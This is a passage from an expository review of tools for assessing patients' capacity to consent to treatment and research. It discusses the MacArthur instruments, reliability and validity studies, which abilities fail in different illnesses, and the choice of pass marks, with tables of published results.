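| Aid to Capacity Evaluation | The patient's own treatment | Understanding, including the right to refuse; foreseeing consequences | Yes, unsure or no for each area |
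| Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument | A vignette | All four abilities, and whether the choice is reasonable | Same questions for everyone; published norms |
| Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment | The patient's own treatment | All four abilities, values and social circumstances | Set questions that the assessor can adapt; visual aids |
| Bedside Capacity Assessment Tool | The patient's own treatment | All four abilities, and whether the reasons fit the patient's values | A list of points to cover, without set wording |
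| U-Doc | The patient's own treatment, or another decision | All four abilities, values, life history, emotions and outside pressure | A form with suggested questions for a written evaluation |

The Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument, developed by the neuropsychologist Daniel Marson and colleagues, includes a test of whether the person made the "reasonable" choice, which Appelbaum and Grisso dropped in 1988. The U-Doc, which follows Swiss law, is the only instrument in the table whose form reminds assessors to examine their own values and conflicts of interest before reaching a judgment.

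The Bedside Capacity Assessment Tool is the brief screen in the table, and its developers advise against using it in complex cases. Other short tests save time by leaving abilities out. The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test requires little training but covers only understanding. Mrs Hale would probably pass it because she could explain her tablet well, even though she believed that her stomach had died. A brief test is most useful for deciding who needs a longer interview, as long as assessors don't treat a pass as proof of capacity.

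Some instruments suit only one treatment. The Competency Interview Schedule is for psychiatric patients whose doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy. Its fixed questions include whether patients feel pressured and whether they believe the staff expect them to stay in hospital.

Interview lengths are harder to compare because developers of treatment instruments have often not reported them. Most interviews about consent to research take less than ten minutes, but the MacCAT-CR, which covers more, took 15 to 20 minutes in its first trial with depressed patients.

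### What a vignette gains and loses

In a vignette interview, everyone discusses the same imaginary patient. In *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults*, Santos, Amaral and Afonso (2026) used a Portuguese instrument of this kind with 60 people aged 60 or over. Each participant heard about a person of their own gender with knee arthritis and answered 19 questions covering the four abilities. The interviewers rated each answer from 0 to 2, for a maximum score of 38.

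When an instrument gives everyone the same facts, researchers can publish norms for it. In interviews about a patient's own treatment, scores depend partly on how the assessor writes the disclosure. As of 2005, nobody had published a test of whether different assessors' versions of the MacCAT-T, or of any other treatment interview with adaptable content, gave the same results.

Santos and colleagues acknowledge that a vignette also cannot reproduce the emotional weight of a real decision, the time pressure or the other people involved. A woman may reason calmly about a stranger's knee but panic about her own cancer. A patient can also do worse on the vignette than on her own decision, because after 20 years with diabetes she may know far more about it than she can learn about arthritis in five minutes. A vignette is also a weaker test of appreciation, because the illness is imaginary.

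Norms also do not show how much ability is enough. The 60 participants all lived in the community, and none had cognitive impairment on a screening test, but their scores ranged from 15 to 34, with an average of 27.1. If all of them could make an ordinary medical decision, a score of 15 is weak evidence that a patient lacks capacity. Santos and colleagues therefore treat the score as an indicator of a person's abilities and leave the judgment of capacity to a clinician who has interviewed the person and consulted people who know them.

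### The MacCAT-CR and 26 depressed women

Appelbaum and Grisso adapted the MacCAT-T for clinical research, where people need to understand that researchers may choose their treatment based on the study's design rather than what would suit them best, which rarely happens in ordinary care.

The first depressed patients to take the MacCAT-CR were 26 female outpatients in Pittsburgh who had just joined a study of psychotherapy for recurrent depression. Their depression was moderate on average. Each woman would have weekly sessions for four to six months. Once stable, she would be randomly assigned to weekly, twice-monthly or monthly sessions for the next two years. None would receive antidepressants.

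The women understood the study well. They averaged 23.3 out of 26 on questions about 13 facts, and nobody scored below 20. They also averaged 6.5 out of 8 for reasoning and 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation. Women with more severe depression did no worse than the others.

To test appreciation, interviewers asked the women what they believed about their own part in the study. One question was whether a woman would see her therapist as often as the therapist thought best for her. The correct answer was no, because the schedule would be set at random, but many of the women earned only partial credit.

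The explanation may have confused the women. The researchers had promised to move anyone who became much worse to a different schedule, and some women took this to mean that doing badly early on could affect which schedule they got. That would be a failure of understanding, and arguably of disclosure. The other possibility is the therapeutic misconception, the belief that research will not interfere with individual care. When asked why they had joined, 80 percent of the women mentioned getting help for their depression, and about a third gave no other reason.

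These motives are weak evidence of a misconception. A woman might want free therapy at a well-known clinic even if chance decides how often she receives it. A better test would be to explain the safety rule again and repeat the question. If she then said that chance would decide, she would only have misunderstood the rule. If she said that the researchers would surely give her weekly sessions because she needed them, she would not appreciate how the study applied to her.

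The high scores are weak evidence of how people would score when hearing about a study for the first time, because all 26 women had already agreed to take part and had heard two full explanations before the interview.

The interviewers repeated the MacCAT-CR eight to ten weeks later. Average reasoning scores hardly changed, but a woman's first score did not predict her second (correlation −0.15). The women's recorded answers suggest that this was because some of them explained themselves more briefly the second time. An assessor who repeats an interview should therefore ask for full answers again, or a patient who is tired of the questions may seem to have deteriorated.

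### Agreement on scores and agreement on verdicts

Since the MacArthur interviews have no pass mark, researchers have to measure agreement on scores separately from agreement on the verdict about capacity.

In the Greek study of the MacCAT-T, Bilanakis and colleagues had three psychiatrists each interview 13 of the 39 patients and score recordings of the other 26. Their scores agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.99 for understanding, 1.00 for appreciation, 0.98 for reasoning and 0.96 for expressing a choice. Because all three scored the same conversations, these figures do not reflect how assessors differ in practice when they explain a treatment or follow up a vague answer.

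Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, studied how well experts agree on whether a patient has capacity. A panel of experts read transcripts of interviews with 40 patients on general medical wards, conducted with the MacCAT-T and a second instrument, and decided whether each patient had capacity. The average kappa was 0.76, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The patients they disagreed about had test results between those of the patients all the experts found capable and those of the patients all the experts found incapable, so the disagreements seem to have been mainly about borderline patients.

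A study at the Maudsley Hospital in London came closer to ordinary practice, because two researchers interviewed the same psychiatric patients separately, one to seven days apart. Of 127 newly admitted patients, 55 completed both interviews. One researcher found that 24 of them lacked capacity and the other found that 25 did, and they gave the same verdict on 50 of the 55. With those proportions, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50.6 percent of the patients, so kappa was

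(0.909 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.82.

The researchers agreed less closely on the scores. A senior clinician also scored the second researcher's interviews, using transcripts and a short summary of each patient's history. In the table below, the kappas for the four abilities include partial credit for near misses. The last figure in the right-hand column is an average over every pair of raters in a group made up of the second researcher and a panel of four experts.

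| | Two separate interviews | Same interview, read with a clinical summary |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Appreciation | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Expressing a choice | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Verdict on capacity | 0.82 | 0.84 |

A second interview lowered agreement on every score but barely changed agreement on the verdict. One reason is that the verdict has only two values, so a patient who scores 5.2 for understanding on Monday and 4.6 on Thursday may have capacity on both days. The researchers also based their verdicts on an ordinary clinical interview, which gave them information missing from the scores. The result supports using the MacCAT-T with a clinical interview, as its developers intended, more than it supports relying on the scores alone.

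The experts agreed more when they knew more about the patient. Their average kappa was 0.60 with transcripts alone and 0.84 when they also read summaries of about 200 words giving the reason for admission, earlier contact with psychiatric services and any risk of harm. Practice may explain part of the rise, because the experts always rated the transcripts without summaries first. The summaries could also make experts agree for a bad reason, if a history of violence or repeated admissions inclined all of them to find a patient incapable.

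When the experts met to discuss their disagreements, they found that they differed mainly over how much inconsistency to accept in a patient. Some thought that a patient who reasoned well at some point, or briefly recognized being ill, had shown enough ability. Others thought that any significant fluctuation meant incapacity. The experts also suspected that they had been more lenient with patients who agreed to treatment.

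Other research has found similar agreement when assessors use an instrument. Bilanakis and colleagues cite a systematic review of psychiatric studies in which the median kappa was 0.81. Agreement was lower with staff who had not conducted the interview. At the Maudsley, researchers asked a member of each patient's clinical team, usually a nurse, whether the patient had capacity, and the average kappa between staff and researchers was 0.51.

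### Judgment without an instrument

In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024) examined how closely doctors agree when they assess capacity without an instrument. A psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a specialist in legal medicine each interviewed 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in Italy. The doctors chose their own questions and rated each ability from 0 to 100.

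The correlations between pairs of doctors ranged from 0.65 (the psychiatrist and the geriatrician, on reasoning) to −0.01 (the forensic psychiatrist and the legal specialist, on expressing a choice). Di Fazio and colleagues conclude that clinical judgment alone is not fully reliable.

The study probably exaggerates the problem. Each doctor discussed an imaginary situation from their own field, so the anaesthetist and the psychiatrist asked patients about different decisions. A patient may reason well about an anaesthetic but badly about antipsychotic drugs. Some of the disagreement could therefore reflect real differences in a patient's ability to make each decision.

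In another respect, the correlations could make agreement look better than it was. If one doctor had rated every patient 30 points lower than another, their ratings would have been perfectly correlated. The doctors also gave ratings rather than verdicts, so their results are not comparable with the kappa of 0.82 at the Maudsley. To find out how much an instrument helps, researchers would need similar doctors to assess the same patients for the same decision, some doctors with the instrument and some without.

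### The lack of a gold standard

Assessors can all make the same mistake, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that an instrument measures capacity. To test validity, researchers would ideally compare an instrument's results with the correct answers, as they might compare a new blood test with a biopsy. No such gold standard exists for capacity, so researchers have mostly compared instruments with expert opinion or tests of general cognition.

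Experts are an uncertain standard because they disagree and do not always apply the legal test. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* reports that clinicians recorded the proper legal criteria in fewer than 15 percent of assessments. In most of the others, they recorded arbitrary criteria or none. Some clinicians may have applied the proper criteria without writing them down.

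Comparison with experts can also become circular. The panel at the Maudsley formed its opinions by reading MacCAT-T interviews, so its verdicts were not an independent check on the MacCAT-T. When doctors' opinions are independent, disagreement is hard to interpret. In some studies of older patients, MacCAT-T results did not match doctors' overall judgments of competence, and researchers inferred that the doctors had overlooked impairment. They may have been right, but the comparison cannot show that the instrument is wrong if any disagreement is treated as the doctors' mistake.

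The usual cognitive test is the Mini-Mental State Examination, which gives up to 30 points for orientation, memory, attention, arithmetic, language and copying a drawing. It contains no questions about the patient's illness or treatment, so patients get the same score whatever decision they face. *Assessment of decisional capacity* notes that critics consider the examination unsuitable for assessing capacity.

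In the Italian study, the patients with schizophrenia averaged 28.3 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, close to the 29.6 of a healthy comparison group. On the reasoning part of the MacCAT-T, however, they averaged 4.4 out of 8, compared with 7.9. The MacCAT-T probably detected difficulties that the Mini-Mental State Examination does not measure. If the cognitive test were the standard, these low reasoning scores would look like errors.

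Researchers also compare capacity instruments with each other. Di Fazio and colleagues developed an interview, the Evaluation of Informed Consent to Treatment, and found that its scores correlated with the corresponding MacCAT-T scores at 0.57 to 0.92. This suggests that the two interviews measure similar things. But both are based on the same four abilities, so if the model leaves out something important, both probably miss it. The MacCAT-T concerns one decision, whereas Di Fazio and colleagues ask how patients usually approach health problems, because Italian judges sometimes need a general picture.

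Bilanakis and colleagues mention British research in which most psychiatric patients who regained capacity approved of their treatment in retrospect, even when doctors had overridden their wishes. Their approval is relevant to whether the treatment was right for them, but it is poor evidence that they lacked capacity when they refused, because a capable person can also refuse a treatment, receive it anyway and be glad that it worked.

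### Whether the scores reflect four abilities

If the model describes four separate abilities, questions about the same ability should tend to produce similar scores. Researchers who gave a French version of the MacCAT-T to people with schizophrenia tested this with a factor analysis. They found two groups of scores, one containing all the understanding scores and another, which they named "reflexivity", containing all the appreciation and reasoning scores. Together, the two groups accounted for half the variation in scores.

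This result gives some support to critics who think that appreciation and reasoning are the same ability. But two abilities can decline together because one illness damages both. Disorganized thinking, for example, could make it hard for a patient both to relate a diagnosis to herself and to compare two drugs. All the French participants had schizophrenia, so the same analysis might produce different groupings in patients with dementia or heart disease.

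The study of depressed women does not settle the question either. Reasoning had the same correlation, 0.27, with understanding as with appreciation. With only 26 women, the first correlation just reached significance and the second just missed it, which makes appreciation seem more separate from reasoning than understanding is. Appreciation was also not significantly correlated with understanding.

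Di Fazio and colleagues' interview provides even less evidence of separate abilities. Its 17 ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99. Alpha measures how closely the answers to different questions rise and fall together, and test developers usually want a value near 1. But in an interview meant to measure four different abilities, such a high value suggests that the questions overlap heavily or that an interviewer's overall impression of a patient affected every rating. The Portuguese vignette had an alpha of 0.73, which is more compatible with someone being strong in one ability and weak in another.

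Appreciation is also hard to measure on its own. It was the weak scale in a German version of the MacCAT-T for psychotherapy. The original MacCAT-T has only two ratings for appreciation, so one doubtful rating can change the score a lot. More questions about what the patient believes, and why, would probably make the scale more reliable.

A single score for "reflexivity" would not show whether appreciation or reasoning had failed in someone like the man who feared that treatment would shrink him, even if the two abilities usually decline together.

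## Which abilities fail in dementia, psychosis, depression and physical illness

Scoring each ability separately is most useful if different illnesses damage different abilities. To find out whether they do, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with someone from the same area who was similar in age, gender, race, education and occupation and had never been in hospital for a mental illness or a heart condition. To find people as poor as many of the psychiatric patients, they put up notices in homeless shelters, barber shops and churches.

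### The MacArthur results

Each patient heard a standard explanation of their own kind of illness and its treatments, and explained it back. They then recommended one of three treatments for an imaginary patient and gave their reasons. The people from the community did the same, but they did not take the test of appreciation because they had no illness to acknowledge.

Grisso and Appelbaum counted a score as impaired if it was very low compared with other participants' scores. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, a companion paper on the same groups, sets the cutoff at two standard deviations below the average for everyone in the study. The main paper lists fixed cutoffs, such as 4 or less out of 10 for understanding and 5 or less out of 14 for reasoning. Judging from the published averages, the two methods give nearly the same cutoffs.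 The table shows the percentage of each group with impaired scores.

| | Schizophrenia (75) | Depression (92) | Heart disease (82) | Community (249) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Appreciation | 22.6 | 11.9 | 2.4 | not tested |
| Reasoning | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| At least one of these | 51.9 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 4.0 |

Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia and three-quarters of those with depression had no impaired score, so being in a psychiatric hospital is poor evidence of incapacity. But patients with schizophrenia were clearly the most likely to be impaired on each of the three abilities.

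The similar percentages in the schizophrenia column do not show that the illness impairs the three abilities equally. The researchers set every cut-off so that few people would fall below it, and they set the one for appreciation especially low. Patients failed on appreciation only if they scored 0 out of 6 for acknowledging their disorder or no more than 2 out of 6 for acknowledging that treatment might help. With a higher cut-off, appreciation would look like the main problem, because 34.7 percent of the patients with schizophrenia scored 3 or less for acknowledging their disorder.

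At least one of the heart disease figures must be wrong. The separate percentages add up to 9.7, so the total could not reach 12.2 even if no patient was impaired on more than one ability. The difference is about two patients. The community participants also look slightly better in the bottom row than they should, because they took two of the tests and the patients took three.

Few people were unable to choose a treatment, and those who couldn't were usually extremely ambivalent. The rate was 2.7 percent among patients with schizophrenia, 7.6 percent among those with depression and 3.7 percent among those with heart disease. These failures probably had little to do with illness, since about 12 percent of the healthy people matched with the schizophrenia group also couldn't choose.

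The true rates of impairment were probably higher than the table suggests. Doctors asked the researchers not to approach some patients, often because they thought them too disturbed, and only about a quarter of the eligible psychiatric patients took part. The researchers also excluded 32 percent of the heart patients who had agreed to participate, because they could not rule out depression or schizophrenia. Low scores might be more common on an ordinary cardiac ward, where some patients are depressed.

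### Different abilities identify different patients

Converting the percentages into numbers of patients shows that the impairments overlapped only partly. In the schizophrenia group, 21 patients had impaired understanding, 18 had impaired reasoning and 17 had impaired appreciation. In total, 39 patients had at least one impairment. The total would have been about 21 if the same patients had done badly on every test, and 56 if nobody had done badly on more than one.

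Impairments in the depression group barely overlapped. Hindmarch and colleagues reprint counts that show 23 impaired scores spread over 22 patients. Another of their counts is one patient too high to fit these numbers, so the overlap may be slightly different, but it was certainly small.

Which abilities the law requires therefore matters a great deal. If a state required only understanding, an assessor using these tests would have reason to look more closely at 21 of the 39 patients with schizophrenia who had an impaired score, but at only five of the 22 such patients with depression.

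*Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions* found no hierarchy of strictness among the legal standards, although earlier writers had suggested there might be one. It concludes that assessors must test each ability that the law requires. They cannot save time by testing only the most demanding ability, because a patient who passes that test may still lack one of the others.

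In ordinary practice, nobody would have assessed most of these patients. Doctors mainly question capacity when a patient refuses treatment, and Grisso and Appelbaum cite a large study in which about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refused, a much smaller proportion than had impaired scores here. Many patients with poor understanding or reasoning presumably consent without anyone noticing their impairment.

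### Schizophrenia and depression

Patients with schizophrenia understood less when their thinking was disorganized. Among those with the lowest understanding scores, 65 percent had marked conceptual disorganization, compared with 15 percent of those with the highest. Hearing the information again in short parts raised the group's average understanding score from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10. But some patients had trouble with more than memory or finding words. Even when they only had to recognize the right information, 31 percent of the patients with schizophrenia scored 5 or less, compared with 5 percent of those with depression and 2 percent of those with heart disease.

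Patients with different diagnoses also had different weaknesses on the reasoning tests. Of the patients with schizophrenia, 43 percent did badly at comparing probabilities, against 11 percent of the people matched with them. Patients with depression did better at this, though still worse than their own matches. The most common weakness among patients with depression was failing to ask for more information before recommending a treatment. More than half got no credit for this, but so did 39 percent of the healthy people matched with them.

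Patients with schizophrenia and patients with depression differed most clearly in appreciation. Those with schizophrenia were much more likely to deny some aspect of their disorder. On acknowledging it, 34.7 percent scored 3 or less, compared with 4.4 percent of those with depression. Similar proportions doubted that treatment could help, 13.0 percent with schizophrenia and 14.1 percent with depression. The doubters with schizophrenia most often believed that the treatment was meant to harm them, while those with depression most often believed that they were too sick for anything to work.

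An assessor who recorded only a low appreciation score would miss whether the patient feels beyond help or thinks the tablets are poison, which affects what to try next. Hearing about people who recovered from an equally severe depression might lead the first patient to reconsider, but it would do little for the second.

Most of the studies Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed also suggest that depression impairs appreciation most, though the effect on scores was usually small. One study in their review tested 40 inpatients whose doctors had recommended electroconvulsive therapy. The 11 with psychotic symptoms scored lower on appreciation than the rest, but none scored below 2 out of 4. Severe depression may affect decisions in ways these tests barely measure, so a good score does not establish that a severely depressed patient has capacity.

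Estimates of how many people with depression lack capacity vary widely. In Hindmarch and colleagues' review, doctors judged one of 35 inpatients incapable in one study and 21 of 96 in another, where all the patients were candidates for electroconvulsive therapy. A third study combined clinical judgment with the MacCAT-T and found that 31 percent of 67 inpatients lacked capacity (95 percent confidence interval 20 to 44). The studies differed in how ill the patients were and how assessors judged capacity, so there is no single rate for depression.

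### Alzheimer's disease

Much of the research on dementia comes from Daniel Marson and his colleagues in Alabama, who used their own vignette interview, the Capacity to Consent to Treatment Instrument. In *Assessing the Competence of Patients With Alzheimer's Disease Under Different Legal Standards*, Marson (1995) compared 15 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 14 with moderate disease to 15 healthy older people. The patients with mild disease did worse than the healthy group on understanding and reasoning, and those with moderate disease also did worse on appreciation. Both patient groups did as well as the healthy group at stating a choice.

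The patients with mild disease and those with moderate disease were different people, so these results only suggest that understanding and reasoning fail early, appreciation fails later and the ability to express a choice remains. Researchers would have to test the same patients repeatedly to observe that sequence.

*Declining medical decision-making capacity in mild AD* (Huthwaite, Martin and colleagues, 2006) followed 20 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 15 healthy people for two years. At the start, the patients were worse than the healthy group at understanding, appreciation and reasoning, but not at expressing a choice. After one year they had not declined significantly on any ability. After two years they had declined on the three abilities that were already weak. They were also beginning to have trouble expressing a choice, although this change was not statistically significant.

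Okonkwo, Griffith and colleagues (2008), in *Medical decision-making capacity in mild cognitive impairment*, compared 116 patients at an earlier stage, with memory problems not severe enough to count as dementia, with 88 healthy people for up to three years. Understanding was the only ability that declined. The patients' understanding scores fell by 0.79 points a year, while the healthy group's rose by 0.61, perhaps because the healthy group was getting used to the interview.

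During the study, 22 of the patients developed Alzheimer's disease. Okonkwo and colleagues estimated that a typical patient who had developed it by the first annual follow-up lost about 3 points for understanding at that time and another 2.2 points each year after that. Patients who did not develop the disease lost about half a point a year.

The decline in understanding probably reflects failing memory. In Marson's interview, patients read and hear a story about a medical problem and two treatments. The interviewer then takes the written version away before asking questions, according to *Reliability of self-report versus the capacity to consent to treatment instrument*. A patient who understood the story but then forgot it will get a low score. She might do better in a conversation where she could keep the page.

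Okonkwo and colleagues' study cannot show which ability failed first, because the patients already did worse than the healthy group on understanding, appreciation and reasoning when the study began. The later results also come from few patients, since recruitment was still going on at the time of the analysis and only 11 had reached their third annual follow-up.

Averages also hide large differences between patients. In a 2007 paper, the same research group had compared 60 patients with mild cognitive impairment, 31 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 56 healthy people (Okonkwo, Griffith and colleagues, *Medical decision-making capacity in patients with mild cognitive impairment*). According to SOAR's *Research Highlights*, a digest of research findings, some of the patients with mild cognitive impairment did well even on understanding.

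Vossberg and colleagues' 2026 study in Düsseldorf supports the idea that understanding is vulnerable early in dementia. The 30 patients scored lower on understanding than the 30 people without dementia, but not significantly lower on the other three abilities. The patients averaged 3.97 out of 4 for appreciation, 7.27 out of 8 for reasoning and 1.87 out of 2 for expressing a choice, compared with 4.00, 7.53 and 1.97 for the people without dementia.

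Vossberg and colleagues found no significant difference in reasoning or expressing a choice, but this is weak evidence that these abilities were intact. With so few participants, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting differences of the size they observed. People with more severe dementia tended to have lower understanding (r = −0.66), but the correlations between severity and the other three abilities were weak or uncertain.

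The appreciation scores are more striking because only one of the 30 patients lost a point, so almost all of them accepted that they were ill and that treatment might help. This may not be typical of early Alzheimer's disease. All the patients were attending a private psychiatric practice and had agreed to join a study of their illness, which someone who denied having a problem would be less likely to do.

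Marson and Vossberg's group also measured different things under the name of appreciation. Marson's patients had to foresee the consequences of a choice in a story, while Vossberg's had to acknowledge their own diagnosis. A man with Alzheimer's disease might insist that his memory is excellent and still see what would happen to the person in the story. We therefore can't tell from Marson's results whether patients lose the ability to believe they are ill before or after they lose the ability to understand their illness.

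The choice of interview can also change whether a person is judged to have capacity. In *Agreement Between Instruments for Rating Treatment Decisional Capacity*, Gurrera, Karel and colleagues (2007) compared three instruments in 79 people with mild to moderate dementia and found only fair agreement on overall capacity.

### Cancer and brain tumours

Heart disease had little effect in the MacArthur study, but a physical illness that damages the brain can impair the same abilities as dementia. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (Hewins, Zienius and colleagues, 2019) is a review of studies on this subject. Among 26 patients with malignant glioma, a cancer that begins in the brain, 54 percent had impaired understanding of a treatment decision, 35 percent had impaired reasoning and 23 percent had impaired appreciation. Among 41 patients whose cancer had spread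 to the brain from elsewhere, the figures were 46, 39 and 17 percent, and only one patient had trouble expressing a choice.

These rates are not comparable with those from the MacArthur study. In the study of cancer that had spread to the brain, researchers counted a score as impaired if it was at least 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of healthy people fall below that cutoff, compared with about 2 percent for a cutoff of two standard deviations.

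Hewins and colleagues think the order of these percentages probably reflects the complexity of the abilities, with understanding the most complex and expressing a choice the simplest. Marson's interview is based on the same idea. But when researchers asked 26 patients with malignant glioma about joining a study instead of having treatment, appreciation was impaired more often than reasoning (31 percent versus 23 percent). The difference is only two patients, so it doesn't establish a different order, but it does show how easily the order can change.

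Another study in the review tested 100 patients with suspected brain tumours and found that 25 percent lacked the capacity to consent to surgery. The surgical team had failed to identify almost half of those who lacked capacity.

People with cancer outside the brain can also score low. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (2026) reports on interviews with 56 people who had advanced lung, oesophageal or liver cancer. They averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding, 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning and 3.46 out of 4 for appreciation. The paper gives no scores for expressing a choice. It compares its results with an earlier study of terminally ill cancer patients, who averaged 3.49 for understanding, 4.50 for reasoning and 3.08 for appreciation.

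The people with lung cancer probably scored lower for understanding than people with early Alzheimer's disease, who averaged 5.08 in Düsseldorf, because they were answering harder questions. Many did not know whether their cancer was curable, what stage it had reached or how urgently they needed treatment. Hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms. Doctors may have explained these things badly, or patients may have found them too painful to take in. The study had no healthy comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the illness.

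About half of those who answered a questionnaire had significant symptoms of anxiety, and slightly more had symptoms of depression. Neither was significantly related to their MacCAT-T scores. In the Japanese study of Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, anxious patients understood less, so anxiety may matter more when memory is already failing.

### Is there an order of loss?

Group averages can suggest an order of losing abilities that no patient in the group follows. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with dementia fail a test of understanding and 20 fail a test of appreciation. It may be that everyone loses understanding first, and 20 of the 40 have gone on to lose appreciation as well. The totals would be the same if 40 patients had lost only understanding and 20 others had lost only appreciation.

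Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by counting the patients who fail appreciation but pass understanding. If understanding always failed first, there would be none. Similarly, if any one ability always failed first, every patient with an impairment would be impaired on that ability. In the MacArthur schizophrenia group, 39 patients were impaired on at least one ability, but only 21 had impaired understanding, and fewer still had impaired appreciation or reasoning, so a fixed order is implausible for schizophrenia. To check this for Alzheimer's disease, researchers would need to follow patients from before their abilities began to decline.

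Differences in test difficulty can also make abilities seem to fail in a particular order. Healthy people in Düsseldorf got full marks for appreciation but lost half a point out of 6 for understanding. A slight mental decline would tend to lower scores on the harder test first, even if it affected both abilities equally. Longer scales can also register smaller changes. The understanding scale in Marson's interview has 78 points, according to SOAR, while the MacCAT-T has a single rating of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing a choice. A patient could become noticeably slower and less certain in choosing and still get the full 2 points.

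In Alzheimer's disease, understanding is usually among the first abilities to decline, reasoning is often weak early on, and patients can generally still express a choice after they have trouble with the rest. Several studies using different interviews support the finding about expressing a choice, including one by Kato and colleagues, in which patients could mostly say what they wanted despite poor understanding. When appreciation declines is much less certain, because it depends on whether patients have to foresee consequences or believe that they are ill.

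Even the finding about expressing a choice does not apply to every illness. In the MacArthur study, more patients with depression failed to choose a treatment (7.6 percent) than had impaired understanding (5.4 percent). Some healthy participants were also ambivalent, so this is weak evidence that depression was responsible. But severe ambivalence can leave a patient with depression unable to decide even when she understands every fact.

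Patients can also regain these abilities, so psychiatric illness should not be seen as a steady loss of them. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a study of psychiatric inpatients after a month of treatment. The odds of regaining capacity were about five times as high for patients with depression as for those with schizophrenia or a related disorder, though the study included only 16 people with depression.

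## Turning scores into a yes-or-no judgment

Scores for the four abilities come in degrees, but the verdict on capacity is yes or no, so someone has to say how much ability is enough. Berg and colleagues complain that legal standards are often too vague to help, since a law that requires understanding may not say how much of it a patient needs. Researchers had not done much better. Most of them had measured patients' abilities without asking which patients should count as incompetent, as Kim (2005) observed in *When Does Decisional Impairment Become Decisional Incompetence?*

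The line between having and lacking capacity would be easy to draw if people fell into two distinct groups, with few in between. *Adjudicative Competence* (2010) reports evidence of this division among criminal defendants, who need a "rational understanding" of the proceedings to stand trial. Medical patients seem different, since the experts in Raymont and colleagues' study disagreed mainly about borderline cases.

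### What a pass mark does

Researchers can set a pass mark based on other people's scores. The MacArthur researchers, for example, counted a score as impaired if it was two standard deviations below the average. Researchers can also choose a fixed score in advance, or let a clinician who has seen the scores decide.

*Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research* (Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2007) allows a comparison of these methods on the same people. The researchers used the MacCAT-CR to interview 91 people with severe mental illness, mostly schizophrenia, and 40 people without psychosis about CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs. Of the 91, 55 were already in the trial, and everyone else imagined being invited. Psychiatrists then watched 101 of the recorded interviews without knowing the scores. By majority verdict,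 they found 25 people incapable of consenting and 76 capable.

The table shows how often various pass marks for understanding would have disagreed with the psychiatrists' judgments. The two statistical marks come from applying the MacArthur rule to the averages reported by Kim and colleagues, who did not propose these marks themselves.

| Pass mark (out of 26) | Origin | "Incapable" people who pass (of 25) | "Capable" people who fail (of 76) |
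|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two standard deviations below the average for people with severe mental illness | 20 | 0 |
| 16 | Fixed score used in CATIE | 11 | 0 |
| 19 | One of the marks Kim and colleagues examined | 5 | 6 |
| 21 | Two standard deviations below the average for people without psychosis | 4 | about 15 |
| 24 | Lowest mark that stops all 25 | 0 | 40 |

The same statistical rule gives a pass mark of 12 or 21, depending on which group the researchers treat as normal, and neither mark shows how much understanding the decision requires. Any pass mark will either pass some people the psychiatrists thought incapable or fail some they thought capable. A mark high enough to fail everyone they thought incapable would also fail more than half of those they thought capable.

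The number of mistakes also depends on how common incapacity is among the people tested. Suppose that 100 people apply to join a study and ten of them lack capacity. With a pass mark of 22, about nine of the ten would fail, but so would about 29 of the 90 who are capable. Roughly three-quarters of the people turned away would be capable. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 lack capacity and the pass mark is 16. About 22 of the 50 would pass, and they would make up nearly a third of those admitted.

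These error rates assume that the psychiatrists were right. They agreed with each other fairly well, but, like the panel at the Maudsley, they based their verdicts on the same interviews that produced the scores. They were also judging capacity to join a relatively low-risk trial. Many writers, including Kim and colleagues, raise the threshold as the choice becomes riskier, but others object.

### Three standards for the same 91 people

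A pass mark can also cover more than one ability. *Prevalence and correlates of adequate performance on a measure of abilities related to decisional capacity* (2007) shows how much this matters. In the study, 91 people aged 50 or over with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder (not the same 91 as in Kim and colleagues' study) heard a description of a hypothetical drug trial and were interviewed with the MacCAT-CR. The study then applied three standards that other researchers had published.

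| Standard | What it requires | Share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict | A minimum score for understanding | 92% |
| Intermediate | A higher minimum for understanding | 81% |
| Strictest | Minimum scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning | 43% |

The rows apply different standards to the same scores. Of the 91 people, 45 passed the least strict standard but failed the strictest, and 42 of those 45 fell short on appreciation, reasoning or both. Raising the pass mark for understanding made some difference, but most of the gap came from requiring appreciation and reasoning, which the two easier standards did not include.

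The strictest standard may not be the most accurate. A test that fails 57 percent of older people with schizophrenia may well fail some who are capable of deciding about a drug trial. But a standard that tests only understanding would miss the incapacity of someone like Mrs Hale, the invented patient who believed that her stomach had died.

### The score of 16 in the CATIE trial

CATIE is the best-known trial to use a fixed score. Its investigators began work in 1999, soon after a national bioethics commission had suggested independent capacity assessments for research participants whose decision-making might be impaired. Some psychiatric researchers thought these assessments would discriminate against their patients and delay research.

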